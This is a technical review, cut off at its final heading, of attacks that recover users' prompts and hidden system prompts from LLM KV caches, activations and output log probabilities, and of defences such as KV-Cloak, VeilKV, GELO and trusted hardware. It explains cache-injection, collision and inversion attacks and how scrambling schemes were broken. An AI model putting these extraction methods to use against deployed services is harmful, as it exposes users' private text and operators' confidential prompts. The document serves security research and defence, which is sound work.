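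To save time, Luo, Shao and colleagues first try the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability, and stop when one is unusually close. This took about five seconds per text on Llama-3.2-1B. Ignoring unlikely tokens cut the time to about two seconds and lowered the score by only 4%, though it would presumably work less well on random passwords.

Stopping early leads to mistakes, because a wrong token can look close by chance. If this happens with 0.13% of wrong tokens and the right token is the 64th one tested, the chance that none of the 63 tokens before it is mistaken for it is $0.9987^{63}$, or about 92%. An error also affects the rest of the text, since the attacker then computes all later candidates from a prefix that contains the wrong token.

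An attacker who can submit their own texts and see the resulting caches can avoid most of these errors. They can measure how far right and wrong tokens typically are from the stolen entry, and use those distances to choose a better cut-off. On one passage analysed in detail, this raised the success rate per token from 91.8% to 100% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Letting the model read the cache

A stolen cache doesn't produce text by itself, because attention needs a query from a new token as well as the cached keys and values. In the injection attack, the attacker loads the cache into a copy of the model and adds an instruction to repeat the earlier text. The model then uses the stolen keys and values as if it had computed them earlier in the same conversation.

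The attacker doesn't have to search through candidates, and one answer from the model is enough, but the attack needs the cache of every layer. The result is ordinary model output, so it can paraphrase the original, leave things out or invent details. The attacker has no direct way to tell which parts are accurate.

### How much text the attacks recovered

Luo, Shao and colleagues tested the attacks on seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The attacker had the exact weights for five of the models and, for the other two, the weights of a related or a separately trained model. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

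| Model that produced the cache | Inversion, first layer | Collision, first layer | Collision with prior knowledge: first / middle / last layer | Injection, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.45 |
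| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.19 | 0.84 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Distilled, attacked with Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.12 / 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, attacked with LLaMA-7B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.02 |

With the exact weights and prior knowledge, the collision attack recovered nearly the whole text from every layer tested. On Llama-3.2-1B, it worked equally well on general instructions and school mathematics problems, so its success doesn't seem to depend on the kind of text.

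DeepSeek made the distilled model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the output of its R1 model. The attacker had only the original Llama weights. The attack worked well only on some layers, though Luo, Shao and colleagues call it "highly effective" in this case. Prior knowledge lowered the middle layer's score to 0.12, from 0.23 with the basic attack. The weak middle layer would protect a user only if the attacker had no other layers, because someone with the complete cache could use the first layer, where the score was 0.87.

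The attack on Llama-2-7B with LLaMA-7B's weights failed completely. The two models have almost the same architecture, although Luo, Shao and colleagues call this a test across architectures. Meta trained the models separately, which was evidently enough to make their keys and values incompatible.

Injection scored about 0.42 on average, excluding the failed case. At that score, the recovered text shares much of the original's wording, but the method isn't reliable enough to recover an account number. Fine-tuning affected injection less than it affected collision. Injection scored 0.42 on the distilled model with the original weights, close to its 0.45 on Llama-3.1-8B itself.

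The injection attack worked best on LLaMA-7B. Luo, Shao and colleagues suggest that older models' larger caches preserve more of the context. That may be right, but LLaMA-7B is the only older model on which they tested injection with matching weights. They also say the attack exploits the model's training to follow instructions. LLaMA-7B had no such training, so part of the effect may come from language models' general tendency to continue or repeat text.

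### How realistic the conditions are

An attacker first needs access to the cache. If they can read the server's ordinary memory, they may find the prompts there too and not need to reconstruct them. Ibrahim and colleagues recovered the prompts of 11 out of 12 earlier users from the memory of one serving program. When part of the computation ran on a graphics processor, they still found nine of their sixteen test markers in ordinary memory immediately after a request, and all sixteen after two more requests. The cache attacks are therefore most useful to someone who can read the storage or network traffic but not the server's memory, or to an operator whose protected hardware hides the prompts but not the cache.

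The second condition, having the right weights, is easy to meet for open models and for the operator of a closed one. But it would prevent an outsider who stole a cache from a closed commercial service from using these three attacks. OpenAI says its prompt cache stores keys and values rather than tokens, which is an obstacle for such an outsider but not for anyone inside the company who has the weights.

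An attacker might not need the exact weights if they can learn from examples. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied groups of AI agents that pass each other their KV caches instead of written messages. Their attacker knows the model family and trains a decoder to reconstruct an agent's private input from the caches that agent sends. Without protection, the attack success rate was between 0.76 and 0.90. Training the agents to keep secrets out of their answers barely helped, because the secrets were still in the cache. In one test with Qwen3-4B, this training lowered the success rate only from 0.87 to 0.85.

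The published success rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model are identical to three decimals on two different benchmarks, for all five methods compared. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the Qwen and Gemma results, from 0.87 to 0.90, are better evidence. The attack targets particular private inputs in a multi-agent system, so its success rate can't be compared directly with ROUGE-L scores for whole conversations.

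### What compression and eviction change

Many servers shrink the cache to save memory, either by storing its numbers less precisely or by deleting some entries. H2O, a well-known eviction method, keeps the entries for tokens that have received the most attention so far and drops many of the others.

Deleting cache entries should affect the attacks differently. Inversion handles each entry separately, so it could still recover the surviving tokens from the first layer of a suitable model, but not the deleted ones. Deletion should hinder collision more, because the attacker has to know the text before each token and can't check guesses against a deleted entry. Luo, Shao and colleagues argue that injection would still work, since eviction usually preserves the gist of the conversation and the model can fill in the rest. This is plausible, but they didn't test any of the attacks on a compressed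 cache.

Storing the cache at lower precision may not do much to prevent recovery. Von Strauss found no collisions between activations after rounding them to 8 bits, so rounded keys and values may well remain distinguishable too, although he didn't test them.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) gives some indirect evidence on injection. The researchers compressed the cache of system prompts that contained both a task and an instruction to keep the prompt secret, then asked the model to reveal the prompts. The model revealed little under light compression, much more under heavier compression, and less again under very high compression. Moderate compression apparently damaged the secrecy instruction before it damaged the rest of the prompt. The tests used ordinary requests to a working service rather than a stolen cache, but they show that a model can still repeat text from a cache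 that has lost many of its entries.

Deleting the entries for a sensitive passage doesn't fully remove it either, because the keys and values of later tokens depend on it. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a testbed for reusing parts of a cache, showed this by accident. The testbed placed a family name before a passage, kept only the passage's cache, and later used that cache to answer a question about the passage. The model reproduced 35 of 100 names. The testbed now computes each document's cache separately, with no user text before it.

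### Larger models

Luo, Shao and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, and none with multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for compressing keys and values further. They expect this method to block inversion, as grouped-query attention usually does, but the method's effect on the other two attacks is unknown.

Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, tested larger models, though with a different attack and only on the first layer. They use the fact that a first-layer value depends on nothing except the token:

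$$v(t) = W_V\, N(E[t]) + \beta_V$$

Here $E[t]$ is the token's embedding, $N$ is a rescaling step and $\beta_V$ is a fixed vector. An attacker can therefore calculate the value once for every token in the vocabulary and use the results as a lookup table.

Yi and colleagues tried this on 3,000 real user prompts and eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They recovered every token, including from caches taken from a running vLLM server. KV-Cloak, the defence that Luo, Shao and colleagues propose, had scrambled these caches. After undoing the scrambling, Yi and colleagues used the dictionary to recover the tokens in each 16-token block, but not their order, which an unprotected cache would have preserved.

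They ran the 14-billion-parameter model in full but only the first layer of the 32-billion-parameter one, so that it would fit on a single graphics processor. The first layer is enough for this attack because later layers don't affect its values. The result doesn't show whether collision or injection works on models of this size. But a complete cache always includes the first layer, so for models with this structure, adding parameters or layers doesn't protect the text from someone who has the weights.

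## Can stored state be scrambled or encrypted?

A copied KV cache is readable because the server stores keys and values exactly as the model computes them. A good defence would store them in a form that the model can use but the holder of a copy can't read. It would also have to leave the model's answers unchanged and take far less computation than a new prefill, since otherwise the operator could delete the cache and recompute it. *CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the combination of privacy, speed and accuracy an "impossible trinity". Researchers have tried five main approaches.

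| Route | Who can read the state | What the user has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nobody exactly, not even the model | That the noise is strong enough | Worse answers |
| Secret transforms and shuffling | Whoever has the secret matrices | That the scheme has no exploitable structure | A little extra computation |
| Ordinary encryption in storage | The server, after decrypting the cache | Whoever holds the keys | Encrypting and decrypting gigabytes |
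| Computation on encrypted data | Only the user | The mathematics and, in some versions, that several companies don't collude | Very slow answers |
| Trusted execution environment | Software inside the protected hardware | The hardware and its manufacturer | Limited protected memory, slower transfers |

### Noise can spoil the answers without hiding the text

Differential privacy is the usual way to measure how much protection noise provides. Apart from a small failure probability, it guarantees that no noisy result is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely for one input as for another. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, so an observer learns little. Luo, Shao and colleagues added noise to the KV cache of Llama-3.2-1B. The model's score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, fell from 0.457 to zero at $\varepsilon = 1$ and was still zero at $\varepsilon = 10^7$. It rose to 0.258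 at $\varepsilon = 10^8$, but the guarantee is meaningless at that level. The collision attack with prior knowledge still recovered the text from the first layer with a ROUGE-L score of 0.97.

The result for LLaMA-7B was even worse. At $\varepsilon = 10^8$, its SQuAD score fell from 0.646 to zero, while the same attack on the last layer still scored 0.98. The attack probably tolerates more noise than the model does because the attacker only has to find the closest of a known set of candidates, whereas the model has to calculate with the noisy numbers at every step of its answer.

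Huang, Hong and Wei (2026), in *DeepInvert*, found a similar trade-off in schemes that disguise text on the user's device before sending it to a server. Their attack learns from text the attacker has disguised and from intercepted data whose original text is unknown. They tested it on nine defences, including DPNR, which adds noise to the activations, and DP-Forward. On medical questions with Llama3-8B, answers under DPNR scored 0.73 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 0.80 without protection, but the attack recovered 95% of the tokens. DP-Forward limited recovery to 8%, but the answers' score fell to 0.02. Some noise-based schemes protected the text and kept the model useful when the task was only to classify a whole sentence, which requires much less detail than writing an answer.

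### Shuffling in a fixed order

A reversible change doesn't have to harm the answers, because the server can undo it. KV-Shield, an early scheme for models running on a user's own device, shuffles the numbers within each key and value vector into a secret order by rearranging the model's weight matrices in advance. An ordinary graphics processor then produces a cache that is already shuffled. A trusted execution environment keeps the secret order and reverses it in the final result.

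Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, point out that this shuffling fails for any model with public weights, because the attacker can compare the public matrix with the rearranged one on the graphics processor. If column 7 of the public matrix appears as column 312 of the rearranged one, the attacker knows that entry 7 moved to position 312. Luo, Shao and colleagues add that a shuffled vector still contains the same numbers, so its statistics can reveal the token. KV-Shield also doesn't work with the position-dependent rotations that most current models apply to keys.

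Shuffling activations leaves their values unchanged, and hiding the weights or regularly changing the order doesn't fix that. According to Yi and colleagues, *Hidden No More* (Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed tokens from shuffled activations by matching candidates one position at a time. When the numbers within a vector were out of order, the attack sorted them before comparing, so their order didn't matter.

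An attacker who compares sorted vectors doesn't have to try different orders, which undermines a common argument for shuffling. Luo, Chen and colleagues note that a vector of 1,280 numbers has 1,280! possible orders, or about $2^{11372}$, far too many to try. *CENTAUR* does more than shuffle, though, and it reduced three reconstruction attacks to average ROUGE-L scores of at most 6.4%, so its protection may well be effective even though this argument for it is weak.

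### How KV-Cloak scrambles a block

KV-Cloak, from Luo, Shao and colleagues, changes the numbers as well as their order. It works on one cache block at a time. For one attention head, the keys of a block form a matrix $K$ with one row for each of its $b$ tokens. KV-Cloak stores

$$K' = S\,P\,(K + A)\,M$$

and does the same with the values. The matrices have different jobs:

- $A$ adds some very large numbers as a marker.
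- $M$ mixes the numbers within each row.
- $P$ puts the rows in a random order, which the server chooses afresh for every block.
- $S$ mixes the rows with each other, so that each stored row contains a little of every token in the block.

A server that has $S$, $M$ and $A$ can undo the mixing, find the marker by its size and subtract it. The rows are still in random order, but attention sums contributions from all earlier positions, so the order of the rows doesn't change the result. Each key already contains its token's position through the rotation, so the server doesn't need to store the random order.

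The fresh order is central to the security argument. Without it, the scheme would be a fixed calculation, $SKM$. Someone who could submit texts and see the stored results could solve for both secret matrices in roughly $b^2d + bd^2$ steps, where $d$ is the number of entries in a row. With shuffling, Luo, Shao and colleagues argue, the attacker would also have to guess the order, which multiplies the work by $b!$. For a block of 16 tokens,

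$$16! = 20{,}922{,}789{,}888{,}000 \approx 2 \times 10^{13}.$$

This is a modest number even if the argument is right. With 128 entries per row, the total is about $6 \times 10^{18}$ steps, whereas a standard 128-bit encryption key has $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. By this reasoning, larger blocks would help a great deal, since 32! is about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$.

KV-Cloak reportedly adds very little computation time. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 15.41 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, or 0.45% of the 3,438.5 milliseconds needed to compute the cache initially (prefill). Encryption with AES, the standard cipher, took 3,020.9 milliseconds per gigabyte in the same test, nearly as long as prefill. KV-Cloak is fast partly because the operator can build $M$ into the model's weights in advance. $M$ then has to consist of rotations of pairs of numbers, with optional scaling, to be compatible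 with the rotation of the keys.

With KV-Cloak in place, the text recovered by all three of the attacks its developers had designed matched the original about as well as random text would. KV-Cloak left six models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, unchanged to three decimal places, and changed their SQuAD scores by at most 0.006.

Yi and colleagues applied a stricter test, which required KV-Cloak to leave the most likely next token unchanged and the logits nearly unchanged. With 32-bit numbers, KV-Cloak passed 99% of these checks when no block mixed real tokens with padding (placeholders that make texts equally long), but none when a block did. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many services use, it passed about 1%. The two sets of results are compatible because small numerical errors can leave benchmark answers unchanged, but KV-Cloak is exactly lossless only in arithmetic without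 rounding errors.

### Why the number of orders was misleading

*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi et al.) shows that the $b!$ argument counts the orders the server can choose, when it should count the different results an attacker can see.

The four tokens "a b c d" can be shuffled into 24 different orders, but all 24 rearrangements of "a a a a" look the same. First-layer values depend only on the token, so a block that repeats one token has identical rows, and shuffling them changes nothing.

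Luo, Shao and colleagues noticed this problem and added the marker $A$ partly to solve it. In the official software, however, the marker occupies only one row. When all the other rows are identical, shuffling changes only the marker's position, so a block of $b$ rows has only $b$ distinguishable results. For a 16-token block, that is 16 instead of about 20 trillion.

More generally, if the marker puts different numbers in $k$ of the rows and nothing in the rest, the count is

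$$\frac{b!}{(b-k)!}$$

which is $b$ when $k = 1$ and $b!$ when every row has its own marker. A different marker could therefore prevent this particular collapse. Yi and colleagues caution, though, that a changed design isn't secure just because one attack on it fails.

The small number of results is harmful only because the software creates $S$, $M$ and $A$ at its first use and keeps them for all later blocks. An attacker who submits repetitive text can see every form in which the scheme stores it, and the differences between these forms reveal enough about the fixed secrets to unscramble other people's blocks. The restriction on $M$ that makes KV-Cloak fast also helps the attacker, who couldn't determine an unrestricted $M$ from the single known vector.

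The attacker needs the model's public weights, a way to submit text, and access to the protected caches for both that text and the victim's. The server must also have used the same secrets to protect both caches. An operator with access to a storage pool could meet all these conditions. Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often real services reuse secrets in this way.

### What the attack recovers

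Yi and colleagues used this attack to recover every token from caches that KV-Cloak had scrambled. They protected each of their 3,000 prompts twice, with different random orders, and got the same result both times. The result covers only complete blocks, so it excludes any tokens in an unfinished last block, which number at most 15 with 16-token blocks. The abstract mentions nine models and eleven configurations, while the results list eleven models and thirteen configurations. Without the two largest models, the list would match the abstract, so the researchers probably added them later.

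The attack doesn't recover the order of the tokens within a block, so Yi and colleagues used a small language model to arrange them into likely text. On 602 of the prompts, it put 28.6% of tokens in the right position, compared with 7.7% for random arrangement within each block. It got only one prompt entirely right. The reconstructed texts had an average similarity in meaning to the originals of 0.947, where identical texts score 1. The randomly arranged tokens scored 0.817, so much of the similarity comes from the words alone. Two GPT models got at most four prompts exactly right, although their task was harder because they received all the tokens of a prompt in one list instead of block by block.

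For many purposes, an attacker doesn't need to know the order of the tokens. A list that contains a drug's name, a diagnosis and a surname is revealing in any order. In another test, the attacker knew the text surrounding a secret and had a list of 100 possible values, such as passwords, card numbers or addresses. The recovered tokens identified the right value 97.5% of the time, counting ties as random guesses. A number is safer if the attacker has no such list. If a model treats each digit as a separate token, a code with six different digits could still be in any of 720 orders.

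Yi and colleagues sent KV-Cloak's developers a detailed report on 3 November 2026, and the developers confirmed the vulnerability on 17 November. They also tried repetitive text on two other shuffling schemes, PermLLM and one from *Hidden No More*, and found that it again reduced the number of distinguishable arrangements to $b$. Yi and colleagues didn't recover users' text from these schemes, and say each would need its own method.

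### Changing the secrets

Replacing the secrets stops an attacker from using what they learned earlier. When Yi and colleagues replaced $S$, $M$ and $A$ but kept their old estimates, recovery fell from 100% to 0.4%. Replacing only $S$ and $A$, so that $M$ could remain in the model's weights, lowered it to 1.7%. But when they learned the new secrets the same way, they recovered everything again. Changing the secrets nightly would therefore only limit how many conversations one successful attack exposes. To prevent the attack, the server must never protect an attacker's text and a victim's with the same secrets, which means it can't reuse one protected cache for both.

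GELO uses a fresh secret for every batch. It is meant for data centres with a few protected graphics processors and many ordinary ones. The protected processor multiplies a batch of activations $H$ by a new random matrix $A$ (unrelated to KV-Cloak's marker), an ordinary processor multiplies the result by the weights $W$, and the protected processor removes the disguise:

$$A^{-1}\bigl((AH)W\bigr) = HW$$

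Even a fresh secret can leak information. The fastest choice for $A$ is a rotation, but a rotation preserves how the entries of the activations vary together, and an observer can calculate this. Belikov and Fedotov therefore add some large random rows to each batch. To test this, they trained a model to detect which of a set of texts were in a batch. With weak added rows, the model assigned 82% of its probability to the right texts, compared with 6% by chance. Stronger rows lowered this share substantially. GELO also checks for unusual repetition and inserts random tokens when it finds any, to guard against the kind of input that defeated KV-Cloak.

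In a test of the basic operations, GELO took 20% to 33% longer than unprotected computation for batches of up to 4,096 tokens. A working prototype was much slower, at 669 tokens per second compared with 3,679, mostly because moving data between processors took so long. The protected processor still handles the keys and values in readable form, so a service would have to keep the cache in protected memory or encrypt it separately.

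Lin, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, 2026) change the model along with the text. The customer secretly renumbers the vocabulary, alters the weights to match, adds noise to hide the renumbering, and gives the altered model to the server. The server runs ordinary software with an ordinary KV cache but handles only disguised tokens. On a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 0 to 3.5%, and the attacks they tried recovered less than 5% of tokens. However, customers need access to the original weights, and customers with different secrets need separate altered models.

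Because the renumbering stays the same, an observer can also count how often each disguised token appears, as with a simple substitution cipher. Lin and colleagues include this kind of attack in their threat model. Still, low recovery by known attacks is weak evidence of security. Several of the same researchers had designed ObfusLM, which also disguises the vocabulary. About a year after ObfusLM was published, Huang, Hong and Wei recovered 73.5% of the tokens in a test on film reviews, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack.

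### Encrypting the stored bytes

Yi and colleagues propose replacing scrambling with ordinary encryption. Their system, VeilKV, encrypts the cache with AES and attaches an authentication tag, a short code that reveals any change to the data. It ties each private part of a cache to its owner, a one-time request number and the current version of the key. If the operator has declared a prefix public, such as a standard system prompt, VeilKV stores it only once, and different customers' private parts can follow it.

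Before the model can use a cache, a trusted component checks all these details and decrypts the data. The decrypted bytes are identical to the originals, so the answers don't change. VeilKV rejected all 493,640 attempts to alter a cache or use it under the wrong identity, and it worked with a running vLLM server.

VeilKV is slow. For Llama-3.1-8B and prompts of 512 to 767 tokens, it typically took 555 milliseconds to protect a cache and 494 to restore it, compared with about 33 and 52 for KV-Cloak without its time-saving change to the weights. The caches in this test used 32-bit numbers and 256 KiB per token, so VeilKV needed roughly three seconds per gigabyte to protect or restore a cache. This is close to the AES speed that Luo, Shao and colleagues measured. At that rate, restoring a cache can take nearly as long as recomputing it.

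Neither measurement shows how fast encryption could be. Luo, Shao and colleagues used serial code without custom GPU routines, and VeilKV is a prototype that moves the data to the CPU for encryption. The case for scrambling depends heavily on encryption being this slow, so faster encryption could remove most of KV-Cloak's advantage.

Encryption protects the cache in storage and in transit between machines, but not while the model is using it. Someone who controls the trusted component or can read the graphics processor's memory at that moment gets the unencrypted attention keys and values. The size of an encrypted cache and when the server reads it also remain visible. VeilKV only simulates the hardware that would release its encryption keys, and it assumes that nobody can replace its record of used request numbers with an older copy.

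### Computing on data the server cannot read

Cryptography can also keep the data secret during the computation. With homomorphic encryption, a server calculates on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result. In secure multi-party computation, several parties each hold a random-looking share of the data and compute the answer together without seeing the whole. This protects the user only if the parties don't pool their shares.

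Both are still too slow for a chat service. Luo, Chen and colleagues report that running the small language model BERT-base once with an existing multi-party system took 881 seconds over a simulated long-distance connection, including 865 seconds to send 66 GB of data. *CENTAUR* is 5 to 30 times faster than such systems because it runs some steps on shuffled data instead. Lin and colleagues cite BumbleBee, which needs about eight minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, so a 100-token answer would take more than 13 hours.

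Trusted execution environments are much faster, because the processor works on unencrypted data. Lin and colleagues report that a system called PipeLLM keeps the loss of throughput on graphics processors with this protection below 20% for models of 13 to 175 billion parameters, by encrypting data before the processor needs it. But many data centres have older processors without the feature. Belikov and Fedotov also warn that some confidential graphics processors don't encrypt their main memory, which would leave the cache readable to anyone who got past the chip's access controls.

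*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a system that needs protected hardware for only part of the work. A confidential virtual machine, an isolated computer within the cloud, keeps the customer's text and KV cache and runs the steps that don't involve the model's weights, including attention. For the large multiplications, it adds a random mask to the activations, sends them to an ordinary graphics processor and subtracts the mask's effect from the result. This hides the text from the cloud company without giving the customer the weights.

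Luo, Yu and Xiao's trained classifier recovered about 97.5% of prompt tokens from the first attention layer without protection, and 1.34% with Talaria. Talaria didn't change the model's answers. It also protects them, whereas an earlier design left them exposed by generating them outside the protected machine. But the proof that Talaria's masks hide the data relies on the masks being random in every direction. Talaria builds them from a smaller set of vectors that the cloud company knows, so the proof doesn't seem to cover the system as described.

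Talaria was faster than the two other confidential designs in the comparison. However, each customer's prompt must go through prefill in its own virtual machine, so the server can't process several customers' prompts together as an ordinary service does. Huang, Zhao and colleagues assume that the cloud company follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it sees. They exclude physical attacks, tampering with the hardware before delivery, and side channels such as timing.

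## What do output probabilities reveal about a hidden prompt?

An ordinary customer of a chat service has no access to the model's activations or KV cache. The service returns text and sometimes log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. Developers use these to judge how confident a model is, but they also depend on the system prompt and anything else the application put before the customer's text. Recovery of text from log probabilities is typically approximate, as Nikolaou and colleagues note, whereas a full set of activations gives the exact text.

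### How unlikely words give a prompt away

Suppose a customer writes "Hello" to two assistants. One has hidden instructions to work for a children's hospital and the other for a wine shop. The probabilities for the first token of the answer might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Next token | Hospital | Wine shop |
|---|---|---|
| Hello | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hi | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Cheers | 0.0001 | 0.004 |

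If both assistants always pick the most likely token, both answers begin with "Hello", and the customer learns nothing from that word alone but can learn something from the third row.

The model computes all its next-token scores from the last layer's activation at the final position. This activation contains traces of every earlier token, and no later step removes the traces that are irrelevant to the next word.

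Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how far back a word can be and still affect a model's next-token probabilities in *Language Model Inversion*. They replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and compared the probabilities before and after. On a standard measure that gives most weight to likely tokens, the difference shrank towards zero as the replaced word got further away. But when they compared the stored 16-bit probabilities bit by bit, differences remained even at long distances, mostly in tokens that the model would almost never choose.

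### The first inverter

To recover the prompt itself from a probability vector, Morris and colleagues trained a second model, called an inverter. They collected 2.33 million instructions, ran them through Llama-2-7B, and trained the inverter on the resulting pairs of prompts and probability vectors. The inverter was T5-base, a small language model that converts one sequence into another. It takes vectors of 768 numbers, so they cut the 32,000 probabilities into 42 pieces and fed each piece in as if it were a word. The attacker needs only many examples of the target model's output, not its weights or activations.

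The inverter exactly recovered 27% of new prompts from the same collection with the base model and 23% with the chat model. These were the first results of their kind and are now mainly of historical interest. Exact recovery with the chat model fell on two sets of prompts that differed from the training data, to 8% for programming requests and 7% for conversations from Anthropic.

One hidden prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck had won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The inverter produced a question of the same form about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. It recovered the structure of the question but got the names wrong, whereas Słowikowski and Majewski found names easier to recover than common words when working from activations.

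Morris and colleagues also tried asking the model to reveal its prompt. The best of their 20 requests worked on 37% of the base model's prompts, a higher rate than the inverter's, but on none of the chat model's. Inversion is therefore most useful against models trained to refuse such requests.

The inverter generally did poorly until it had almost all of the vector's 32,000 probabilities, although the probabilities of the most likely tokens helped more than the others. The researchers apparently used an inverter trained on complete vectors, so one trained on partial vectors might do better. A separate inverter given only sampled text did not recover any prompt exactly, though it got many of the words right.

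### Why 4,096 numbers can replace 32,000

The early inverter used the probabilities at only one output step. An answer has many steps, but 32,000 numbers for each would be a lot to collect and store. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) found in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that most of these numbers are redundant. Their method is called PILS, for prompt inversion from logprob sequences.

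Llama-2-7B computes its 32,000 logits $\ell$ from a last activation $h$ with only 4,096 entries:

$$\ell = W h$$

The matrix $W$ has one row $w_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. To get log probabilities, the model subtracts the same number from every logit, so that the probabilities add up to one. That number cancels out when we compare token $i$ with some fixed reference token $r$:

$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r)\cdot h$$

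Each difference is a weighted sum of the 4,096 entries of $h$, so any 4,096 independent differences are enough to recover $h$. The attacker needs 4,097 probabilities to calculate them, and the other 27,903 add no information. Some tokens have nearly dependent rows in $W$, so Nazir and colleagues used 100 extra tokens.

This compression makes the data about 7.8 times smaller. Sixteen output steps take 65,536 numbers instead of 512,000. The training set of two million 16-step answers filled more than 500 gigabytes and would have needed about four terabytes uncompressed. The reduction is larger for models with bigger vocabularies. Nazir and colleagues estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo would require about 4,600 probabilities per step, compared with 100,277 for the earlier method.

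The attacker doesn't need to know $W$, because the compressed vector is $h$ multiplied by an unknown but fixed matrix, and the inverter learns from examples how to recover text from it. A service that returns enough probabilities therefore reveals the model's last activation, transformed by that matrix. There is no efficient way to calculate the text from that one vector, so PILS relies on a trained inverter and often gets some of the words wrong.

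### How many prompts PILS recovers

The table shows the share of prompts recovered word for word from Llama 2 Chat. Output2prompt, a 2024 method, uses only the text of the model's answers.

| Inverter | Held-out instructions | Programming requests | Anthropic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, one step | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Output2prompt, text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
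| PILS, trained and tested on 16 steps | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| PILS, trained on 16 steps, tested on 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| PILS, trained on 32 steps, tested on 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

An inverter trained on 16 steps did better when given 32, which surprised the researchers. They report a gain of 5 to 27 points in their abstract, but in their detailed results the gain in exact recovery ranges from 0.2 points for Llama 3 on the Anthropic conversations to 33 points for Llama 2 Chat on the programming requests.

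More steps help partly because models repeat their prompts. Chat models tend to paraphrase the question in their answer, and a detail from the end of the question may not come up until late in the answer. In one example, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" only after the answer had reached "fear". Some of the improvement therefore comes from the wording of the answer rather than the hidden probabilities. Output2prompt, which uses no probabilities, recovered twice as many programming requests as the one-step inverter.

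Hidden system prompts, the most obvious target, were much harder to recover. PILS recovered none of them well enough for Nazir and colleagues to report an exact-recovery rate. Its token F1 score was 38 on one collection and 34 on another, compared with 89 on the held-out instructions. Further training on 50 similar system prompts raised these scores to 51 and 44. The researchers think system prompts are harder to recover because developers train chat models not to reveal them. Length may also matter, since they are often far longer than the instructions PILS learned from.

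### Attacking a different model

Training the inverter took about a week on four graphics processors, so an attacker would want to reuse it on other models. But another model may have a different vocabulary, and its vectors have different meanings. Nazir and colleagues use the tokens that both vocabularies contain (24,184 out of about 32,000 for Llama 2 and Mistral). They calculate which activation in the original model would have produced the most similar probabilities for these tokens, then pass that activation to the inverter.

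PILS worked poorly on models it wasn't trained on. On the held-out instructions, its token F1 fell from 84 for the original model to 47 for the larger Llama 2 13B and 38 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Output2prompt, which uses only text, scored 61 on Mistral and was also well ahead of PILS on the other two collections. Nazir and colleagues suspect that PILS relies on numerical quirks of the model it was trained on, whereas a text-only inverter has to learn patterns that many models share. An attacker who wants the high recovery rates in the table therefore needs a lot of output from the specific model they are attacking.

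### The same words or the same behaviour

Output text contains less detail than output probabilities, and different prompts can lead to the same answer. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3-1" and "1+1". Both yield "2", so someone who sees only the answer can't tell which one the user typed.

Their own attack uses the target model as part of the inverter, so it requires the model's weights. It recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly, averaged over eight collections, but only 0.4% of system prompts, or two out of 500. However, GPT-4o gave the recovered system prompts a score of 94 out of 100 for how well they matched the originals. Both results would make sense if the inverter usually recovers what the instructions are about but not their exact wording.

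In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) try to recover a prompt that leads to a similar answer, even if it isn't the original. They train a model to predict text backwards, from each token to the one before it. Most of its training data is text that the target model generated, and it then learns from a few hundred real prompts and answers. Given a single answer, the backwards model generates a plausible prompt that could have come before it.

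Against Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, this method scored a token F1 of 64, compared with 21 for the best version of Output2prompt in the same test. But the recovered prompts were no closer in meaning to the originals, with a similarity of 86 compared with 89 for Output2prompt. When Suhail and colleagues fed their recovered prompts back into the model, the new answers had a similarity of 88 to the original answers. Against Llama 2 7B, token F1 dropped to 12, but the similarity in meaning was still 84.

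They also report an "exact match" of 65% for Qwen, which is probably the share of tokens that match. It can't be the share of prompts recovered in full, because each of those prompts would have a token F1 of 100. The average F1 would then be at least 65, and it was slightly lower.

A competitor can copy an application using a prompt that works like the original. That prompt doesn't reveal the customer's name or the access code in the original to an attacker, unless the answer happens to contain them.

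### What services return now

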